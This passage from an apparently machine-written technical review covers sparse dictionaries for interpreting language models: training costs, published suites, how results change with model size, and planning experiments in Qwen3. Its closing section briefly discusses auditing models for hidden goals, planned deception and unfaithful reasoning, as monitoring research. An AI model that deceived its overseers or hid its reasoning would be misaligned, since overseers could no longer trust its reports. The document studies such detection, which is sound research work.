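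For crosscoders and CLTs, McDougall and colleagues start from dictionaries trained on individual layers. Joining these together gives many latents that represent the same concept at different layers. To reduce this duplication, they select latents layer by layer, marking the later-layer latents most similar to each one they select and avoiding those. They measure similarity by the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder row. Because the single-layer dictionaries use Matryoshka training, they can take the first latents from each, which tend to be the broadest. They start training the combined dictionary with a high target L0 and lower it to the final value over 50,000 steps.

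This shortens training because single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to spread over many chips, but McDougall and colleagues don't say by how much. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions ended training fairly similar to their starting values. The researchers take this as a sign that the starting directions were good. It could also mean that training settled on a solution near its starting point and missed a better one further away. A crosscoder trained from random weights would help tell these explanations apart.

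### A short correction against the model's output

Neither the usual training loss nor explained variance reflects how reconstruction errors affect the later layers. End-to-end training adds a loss term for how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another).

End-to-end training runs the model twice for every token, once with the original activation and once with the reconstruction, and then does a backward pass. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) counts this as four times the compute of one forward pass. The model can't stop at the layer under study, and dictionaries can't share a run because each produces its own reconstruction. Karvonen calculates that running the model for six dictionaries at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute as in ordinary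 training.

His alternative is to train the dictionary in the ordinary way and use the more expensive loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½ × (squared error + α × KL divergence)

The program sets α in each batch to make both terms the same size. If the squared error is 0.2 and the divergence 0.001, α is 200, and the total stays at 0.2. Any sparsity penalty therefore keeps its relative weight, and the researcher doesn't have to retune it.

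This fine-tuning step removed 20% to 50% of the damage to the model's predictions, measured by delta LM loss. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at 20. It adds a small amount of compute to ordinary training. At 8 billion FLOPs per token, running Gemma 3 1B for this step takes about seven minutes per dictionary on an H100. For a suite of 78 narrow dictionaries, it would add about nine hours to the original 43.

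Karvonen compared the fine-tune with corrections that need less compute. One of them, from *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), adjusts the language model to work better with an unchanged dictionary. That can also reduce the damage, but the researcher is then studying a slightly different model. The corrections gave similar benefits, and combining them added little, which suggests that they fix the same error. A very small adjustment to the dictionary gave more than half of the gain.

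It is less clear that the latents become more useful. On SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU dictionaries improved at classifying texts and on the RAVEL editing test but got worse at removing spurious correlations. Chanin later advised against using the spurious correlation test, so the decline may not mean much. Karvonen expects circuit analysis to benefit most, because smaller reconstruction errors leave less of the model's computation unexplained in the error terms.

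### Cross-layer transcoders on modest hardware

*CLT-Forge* combines several of these methods in a library for training CLTs. To save disk space, the library finds the largest absolute value at each layer, divides the range into steps that an 8-bit number can represent, and rounds every value to the nearest step. If the largest value is 12.7, the steps are 0.1 apart and 3.23 becomes 3.2. The library then applies general-purpose compression. Rounding and compression together reduce storage by a factor of 4 to 7 compared with 16-bit numbers, and lower reconstruction quality by 2% to 3%. Using 4 or 2 bits reduces storage by a factor of 7 to 12 but causes larger errors.

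Sharding divides the CLT's latents among several chips, so the CLT can be too large for any one chip to hold. With eight 80-gigabyte chips, the library can train a CLT with about 1.5 million latents and 27 billion parameters for Llama 3.2 1B. Sharding doesn't reduce the total memory or compute needed.

The library also has low-rank fine-tuning, which adapts an existing CLT to new data. It keeps each large matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a decoder matrix of 65,536 × 2,048, a correction of rank 16 has 16 × (65,536 + 2,048) = 1.1 million parameters, less than 1% of the original 134 million, so the optimiser needs far less memory. *CLT-Forge* gives no measurements of how well the adapted CLTs work.

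On GPT-2 small, training a CLT with 24,576 latents per layer on 209 million tokens took just over five hours on eight H100s, and the CLT explained 75% of the variance. The library's CLTs for this model reached about 80% with 100 active latents per token in total. On standard prompts, such as asking for the opposite of "large", the replacement score was about 0.8 and completeness about 0.95. These prompts are short and easy, so the scores may not hold for harder ones.

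This CLT was trained on eight H100s but may not need them all. Its roughly 1.7 billion parameters take up 27 gigabytes during training, which would fit on one chip. The formula for a dense dictionary gives 2.1 × 10^18 FLOPs, or a little over one H100-hour at half the peak speed, while the actual run took about 40 H100-hours. Part of the difference comes from its 32-bit precision, which is much slower on this chip than the 16-bit precision assumed in the formula. The remaining difference suggests that a small group might save more by improving its code than by renting more chips.

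### Using published dictionaries

Using a published suite avoids training and takes much less memory. The weights of the smaller CLT for Gemma 3 1B take up about 9 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with at least 70 during training. CLTs have also been published for small models outside the Gemma family. On the forum LessWrong, Jakob Hansen links to a set for Qwen3 models that works with *circuit-tracer*. The developer of candle-mi, a software package, describes running one of Anthropic's poetry-planning experiments on a single GPU, using a CLT with 524,000 latents for Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia runs the models on its own servers, so users need only a browser, but they can study only the models and dictionaries it hosts.

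A suite also limits what a researcher can study. Gemma Scope 2 has no autoencoders for the neurons inside the MLP sublayer, so someone who wants to decompose them has to train a new dictionary. For most layers, the only target L0 values are 10 and 100, so a researcher who needs a value in between has to use one of the four layers with more options.

The training text is harder to work around. McDougall and colleagues trained the original dictionaries on text like that used to train Gemma 3, so the dictionaries may lack latents for distinctions that matter in medical records or an unusual programming language. In Google DeepMind's detection test, for example, latents worked better after further training on chat data. A suite also describes the published model, not a copy that a company has fine-tuned for its own use.

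Continuing to train a published dictionary is a compromise between reusing it unchanged and training a new one. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports a run of this kind that took only 22 minutes. That run changed the dictionary's activation function rather than adapting the dictionary to a new subject, so it doesn't show how much text a new subject would need.

Published suites can also support checks that would otherwise take a lot of compute. For the four layers with more options, Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained from different random seeds at one combination of width and L0. Researchers can use them to check whether a latent reappears in another training run before relying on it.

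## What changes from small models to large ones

Most of what researchers know about dictionaries comes from models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The most serious safety questions concern far larger models, so it matters which findings also hold for them. The evidence is uneven, because some comparisons vary only the size within one model family, while others compare a study of a small model with a different study of a large one.

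### Reconstruction

The most detailed measurements come from Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK dictionaries on a family of OpenAI models of increasing size. The models all shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, and the largest was GPT-4 itself. Gao and colleagues measured error as the fraction of variance left unexplained.

The lowest error that a given amount of compute could reach followed a power law plus a constant, except for the smallest dictionaries. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removed the same proportion of the error above that constant.

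They also trained dictionaries on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, and fitted the error to the width M and the number of active latents k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't depend on M, so it is the error that would remain at any width. Converted to explained variance, the formula gives:

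| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 58% | 66% |
| 1 million | 64% | 72% |
| 16.8 million | 70% | 77% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 82% |

At the narrowest width, raising k from 32 to 128 helps more than making the dictionary eight times as wide. The formula only applies while k is far below n, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches n. The last row is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a dictionary can't represent sparsely.

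A wider dictionary also has lower error partly because each choice of latent conveys more information. Picking one latent out of 131,072 conveys 17 bits, and picking one out of 16.8 million conveys 24. The wider dictionary can therefore describe an activation more precisely with the same number of latents, 32, whether or not they match features of the model.

With k fixed at 32, dictionaries for larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and each doubling of the width reduced the error by less. The number of tokens needed for full training grew as M^0.65 for GPT-4, where M is the number of latents, only slightly faster than for GPT-2 small. A dictionary 16 times as wide would therefore take about 97 times as much compute to train fully on GPT-4, compared with 84 times on GPT-2 small.

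Researchers trained the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, at one layer five-sixths of the way through the model. It still lost much of the information GPT-4 uses to predict text, as measured by the delta LM loss. Many of its latents did not yet have a single clear meaning when the researchers looked at random activations as well as the strongest ones. The training text came in pieces of 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

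To test how often stored activations can be reused, Koriagin and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 32,000 latents and k = 32 near the middle of three open models, again from one family (Qwen3). After 1.28 billion tokens, the best explained variance was 0.796 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.743 for Qwen3-8B, so the larger model's dictionary left 26% more variance unexplained.

Part of that gap comes from keeping the width fixed. Activations have 2,048 numbers in the 1.7B model and 4,096 in the 8B model, so a dictionary of the same width has an expansion factor of about 16 in the smaller model and 8 in the larger. On Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the width from 32,000 to 64,000 raised explained variance by 0.022. If Qwen3-8B gained as much, that would close about 40% of the gap. Both models also had the same limit of 32 active latents, which may explain some of the rest.

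The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run. The choice of layer also affects explained variance, which differed by up to 0.032 across three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. That is more than half the difference between the two Qwen3 models.

### Why explained variance is hard to compare between models

Two models can also get different scores for reasons that have little to do with their dictionaries. In many transformers, a few tokens have extremely long activations that point in nearly the same direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction gets a high score even if it misses much of the rest. Their dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance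 overall, but only 67% outside that direction.

If the main direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the true error on everything else is 1 / (1 − w) times the reported error. The table gives this factor for some of the models. For the 50 latents whose removal most damages the model's predictions, the last column gives the share that reappeared when Delisle and Tan trained a TopK dictionary from another random start.

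| Model | Main direction's share of variance | Factor | Important latents that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 15 | 9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 28 | 10% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 23 | 10% |
| GPT-2 small | 97.0% | 33 | 5.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 4.6 | 80.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 3.3 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 32 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 890 | 6% |

If a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and one for Gemma 2 9B each missed 20% of the variance outside the main direction, explained variance would be 95.6% for the 2B model and 94.0% for the 9B model. The larger model would seem harder to reconstruct, even though both dictionaries did equally well on the variance that matters.

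The low figures in the last column have the same cause. If the main direction is (1, 0), one latent pointing along it can rebuild the activation (1.2, 0). So can two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a value of 1, because their second components cancel. TopK doesn't penalise the larger total value this takes, so if there are spare latents, each training run can produce a different combination. Removing one of the two latents leaves the other's second component uncancelled, which disturbs the later layers and makes the removed latent look important. Delisle and Tan largely fixed the problem by training on activations without the main direction and adding it back afterwards.

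This problem depends more on the model family than on size. The three Pythia models give almost the same result across a 43-fold range of parameter counts, while the two Gemma 2 models show the opposite pattern. The result from Pythia-160M therefore holds for Pythia-6.9B but not for Gemma 2 2B.

Very long activations probably explain little of the difference between the Qwen3 models, because Koriagin and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4. This scaling prevents a few very long activations from dominating the average.

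### Coverage

The public suites differ in how much of a large model they cover:

| Suite | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | 270M and 1B: every layer, three sites, transcoders and CLTs | 4B, 12B and 27B: the same, without CLTs |
| Qwen3 suite by He and colleagues | 1.7B and 4B: every layer, three sites | 8B: residual stream in the first nine layers |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 1.7B and 2B: every layer, residual stream | 8B to 35B: the same |

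Only the suite by He and colleagues shows the expected drop in coverage, from 84 sites in the 1.7B model to nine in the 8B model. They trained it on 14 graphics processors and describe the release for the larger model as partial. They also mention Llama Scope, an earlier suite from another group, which covers every layer and sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B. Full coverage of open models with up to about 35 billion parameters therefore depends on resources, and several teams have had enough to provide it.

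McDougall and colleagues used the same two standard dictionary widths, 16,384 and 262,144 latents, for all five Gemma 3 models. Activations have 640 numbers in the smallest model (270M) and 5,376 in the largest (27B), so the expansion factor falls from 410 to 49 for the wide dictionary and from 26 to 3 for the narrow one. Larger models need more latents to reach the same error, so although the dictionaries cover every layer, they describe the 27B model more coarsely than the 270M one.

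The Qwen team instead kept the expansion factor at 16 for all of its ordinary models, so its dictionaries grow from 32,000 to 80,000 latents. The number of active latents stays at 50 or 100 per token at every size, which may still put the larger models at a disadvantage.

Two larger models in *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters on any one token. Their activations have 2,048 numbers, as in Qwen3-1.7B, so training a dictionary of a given width takes the same compute for all three, apart from running the model. However, 32,000 latents may not describe the larger models as well as they describe the small one. The Qwen team also released dictionaries four times as wide for the larger models, to capture finer distinctions.

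Outside groups can't train dictionaries on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so coverage of those models depends on the developer. OpenAI's published dictionary for GPT-4 covers one layer, and the 2024 work by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic also covered a single layer, in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were alive. The GPT-4 dictionary was half as wide but had more live latents, about 15 million, because so few died. Width alone is therefore a weak measure of how much of a large model a dictionary covers.

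Circuit tracing requires transcoders for every layer of a model, and for large models these have been rarer than autoencoders. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe their study of Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters as the largest of its kind on open models, and attribute the limit on size to the lack of open transcoders. Gemma Scope 2 partly fills this gap with transcoders for the 12B and 27B models.

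Once the transcoders exist, a small laboratory can use them on a model of this size. Hanna and Ameisen report that computing a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14B model. Their experiments can run on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, or in about a day on one H200, a newer data-centre chip. They recommend 3 terabytes of disk space for the models, transcoders and graphs.

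### Planning a word ahead

The same study is the most direct test of whether small models contain the mechanisms that researchers look for in large ones. Hanna and Ameisen compared five instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on tasks that may require planning. They also tested the behaviour of the 32-billion-parameter model, for which they had no transcoders.

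They say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

A classifier can predict a later word from information in the activations that the model mostly does not use. Researchers asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal, and trained a small classifier to predict which of four animals would appear. On Qwen3-8B, it reached an F1 score of almost 0.6 from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, this produced the other animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change.

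In the main experiments, the model had to choose a short word whose form depends on the word after it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it should continue with "an", because "accountant" comes after that. In each task one form is more common, so a model that can't plan can still do well on that form by always choosing it. The table gives recall for the rarer form, meaning how often the model chose that form when it was correct.

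| Choice | Prompts | Rarer form | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | "an" | Zero up to 1.7B, rising at 4B and 8B, above 0.8 at 14B |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | "is" | Very low up to 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| "el" or "la" (Spanish) | 411 | "la" | Rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

In the second task, a prompt describes a group of animals, says that some have left, and asks how many remain. The small models could work out the number but did not use it in time to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right verb, every model gave the right number. Given the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

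The researchers then traced attribution graphs with per-layer transcoders. In Qwen3-14B, latents for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they fed into latents that promote "an". To find such latents automatically, the researchers looked for latents that were active at the last token of the prompt and met one of two criteria: they promoted the planned word, or the word appeared in at least five of the ten examples that activated them most strongly.

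Interventions confirmed that these planning latents affect the choice between "a" and "an". Setting them to zero made the correct answer less likely when it was "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts where "a" was correct, perhaps because the model can get these right by default. Multiplying randomly chosen latents didn't help.

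The "accountant" latents influence the choice of "an" mostly through other latents, including those for the article. When the researchers changed the planning latents while freezing all the others, the effects became much weaker. This counts against the simpler explanation that the direction of the "accountant" latents resembles the output direction for "an", which would let them promote the article without any planning.

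The interventions also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that these models have an early form of the same mechanism. Both models had far fewer active planning latents on prompts where they failed than on prompts where they succeeded. The two smallest models seldom had any, while the 14B model had many whether it succeeded or failed.

Differences between the transcoders are unlikely to have created this trend. All of them had 163,840 latents, an expansion factor of 80 for the 1.7B model but 40 for the 8B model. This should have made planning latents easier to find in the smaller model, yet they were more common in the larger one. The transcoders may still have missed some planning features. In the counting task, for example, the researchers found more latents for the answers 1 to 3 than for higher numbers. They could not tell whether the models lacked separate representations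 of the higher numbers or the transcoders had failed to learn them.

### Rhymes in Qwen3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Choosing an article requires planning only one word ahead. The rhyme experiment described earlier is a harder case. In that experiment, latents for "rabbit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, before the model had begun the line. When Lindsey's group changed the planned word, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, so it met both conditions.

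Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen3. They had the 32B model write 985 first lines on 43 topics and asked each model to add a rhyming second line. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and a matching vowel about 80%, while the smallest models mostly failed.

In the larger models, the graphs showed a mechanism with little planning. The rhyme has little influence on how the model begins the second line. Near the end of that line, latents that respond to the last few words of a line of verse become active. They cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, where latents for the rhyming sound are active, and to carry that sound forward. When the first line ended in "stayed", this led the 14B model to end the second with "laid".

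Changing these latents had the predicted effects. When the researchers strengthened the near-end-of-line latents at the start of the second line, the models rhymed more than two words early, and when they reversed the latents, the models seldom rhymed. Attribution graphs normally don't show this sort of step because their attention patterns are frozen, so the researchers had to intervene in the original model to establish it.

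To test whether the models plan ahead, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line. They multiplied the latents for that line's rhyme sound by −3 and added those for a different sound at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning.

If the model were planning backward, it should also have chosen earlier words that made the new rhyme easier to reach. The researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the changed one, then had the model finish each while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changes to the earlier words had not made the rhyme easier to reach.

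A few graphs for the largest models contained latents for a specific upcoming word, such as "night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these latents while the models continued ordinary children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word, such as "in the night". This is planning over a few words, but it occurred in only a small minority of the couplets, and the results depended on how much the researchers strengthened the latents.

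The trend from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters comes from one model family, so size is a plausible cause. The difference between Qwen3-14B and Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to attribute to size, because it comes from separate studies of models with different training, Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, and the Haiku study used cross-layer transcoders. Haiku's training may matter as much as its size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to reward planning, because the training text always supplies the correct next word, even after the model has predicted the wrong one. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own text, including its mistakes, which may reward planning more.

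Other circuits seem to change less with model size. Hanna and Ameisen say that the circuits for answering a question in two steps, such as finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas, look similar in Gemma 2 2B and in Claude. This is a judgement about the general shape of graphs that were grouped by hand and came from different kinds of transcoder. But it shows that at least one mechanism in a far more capable model has a recognisable counterpart in a small one.

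### What developers do with them

A developer that trains a suite for its own models can use it during training as well as afterwards. *Qwen-Scope* describes several such uses. In one, the Qwen team studied a fault in which the model mixes Chinese into an answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by how active they were on a faulty answer and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing it while the model wrote kept the answer in English. The team also added a term to the fine-tuning loss that discourages such latents from activating, so that the model would learn not to switch languages.

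Another fault is endless repetition, which is so rare that reinforcement learning seldom has an example to penalise. The team strengthened latents related to repetition to make the model repeat itself, then used these answers as negative examples. Dictionaries suit this task better than most steering tasks because the latents only have to produce some usable examples, without detecting every case or leaving the rest of the text unharmed.

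A third use is to compare benchmarks without testing a set of models on them. The team records which latents are active at the last token of each question. If later questions activate few new latents, the benchmark is probably repetitive. If two benchmarks activate nearly the same latents, they probably test similar skills. The method assumes that each latent corresponds to a small skill, but latents often respond to wording and format, so two benchmarks could also look alike because they phrase their questions similarly.

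The team also used latents to build a classifier for toxic text. Toxicity has plenty of labelled examples, and in the comparisons described earlier, a linear probe usually did at least as well as latents on such tasks.

McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they are less interested in designing new autoencoders than in tracing large circuits and in practical tasks such as finding out why a model behaves strangely. They call for tasks on which researchers can compare dictionaries with simple alternatives, including ones that don't use the model's internals.

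Hanna and Ameisen's list of open problems includes audits to find out whether a model reasons as it claims to, plans to deceive or pursues a hidden goal. This is much harder than explaining the choice between "a" and "an", because there may be no single word that reveals the goal. They propose tracing influences back from a broader action instead, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. The researcher would first need a direction in activation space that represents the action, which could come from a probe or a difference of means. Those methods take less compute and would identify what to explain, after which the transcoders would help explain it.

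Hanna and Ameisen nevertheless call monitoring a model's planning in this way a significant technical challenge. The more worrying cases don't arise reliably in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, because these models aren't capable enough. One such case, seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is a chain of reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Hanna and Ameisen could not study this in Qwen3 because the models struggled with the tasks.

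### Small models as a test bed

Working on small models is easiest to justify when the question is about the method itself. Gao and colleagues report qualitatively similar results in every experiment they ran on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a curve to the value of new activations, and it also kept its shape across models, although they had to refit its level for each model and tested only one width.

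The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to large models than its size. In Gao and colleagues' data, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew as dictionaries got wider, so comparing narrow dictionaries would identify the better method but underestimate its benefit. Reconstruction error is also larger on larger models unless the dictionary grows with them. So even if an attribution graph explains most of a small model's output, error terms may account for more of the output in a large model's graph.

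A drawback of small models is that they may lack the behaviour being studied. Hanna and Ameisen found that the two Qwen3 models below 3 billion parameters always write "a" and have almost no planning latents. If they had tested only those two, they could reasonably have concluded that Qwen3 models don't plan, but the 4B model, the next size up, is a counterexample. The 14B model might similarly give the false impression that Qwen3 models don't make longer plans.

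A mechanism found in a small model is therefore a useful guide to what to look for in a larger one, particularly in the same family, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that larger models lack it. The planning experiments suggest when a larger model is worth the extra cost. The 4B and 8B models had a weaker form of the same mechanism and sometimes failed to use it, so researchers could compare their successes with their failures. That comparison wasn't possible in the smallest models, which almost never had the mechanism, or in the largest, which nearly always did.
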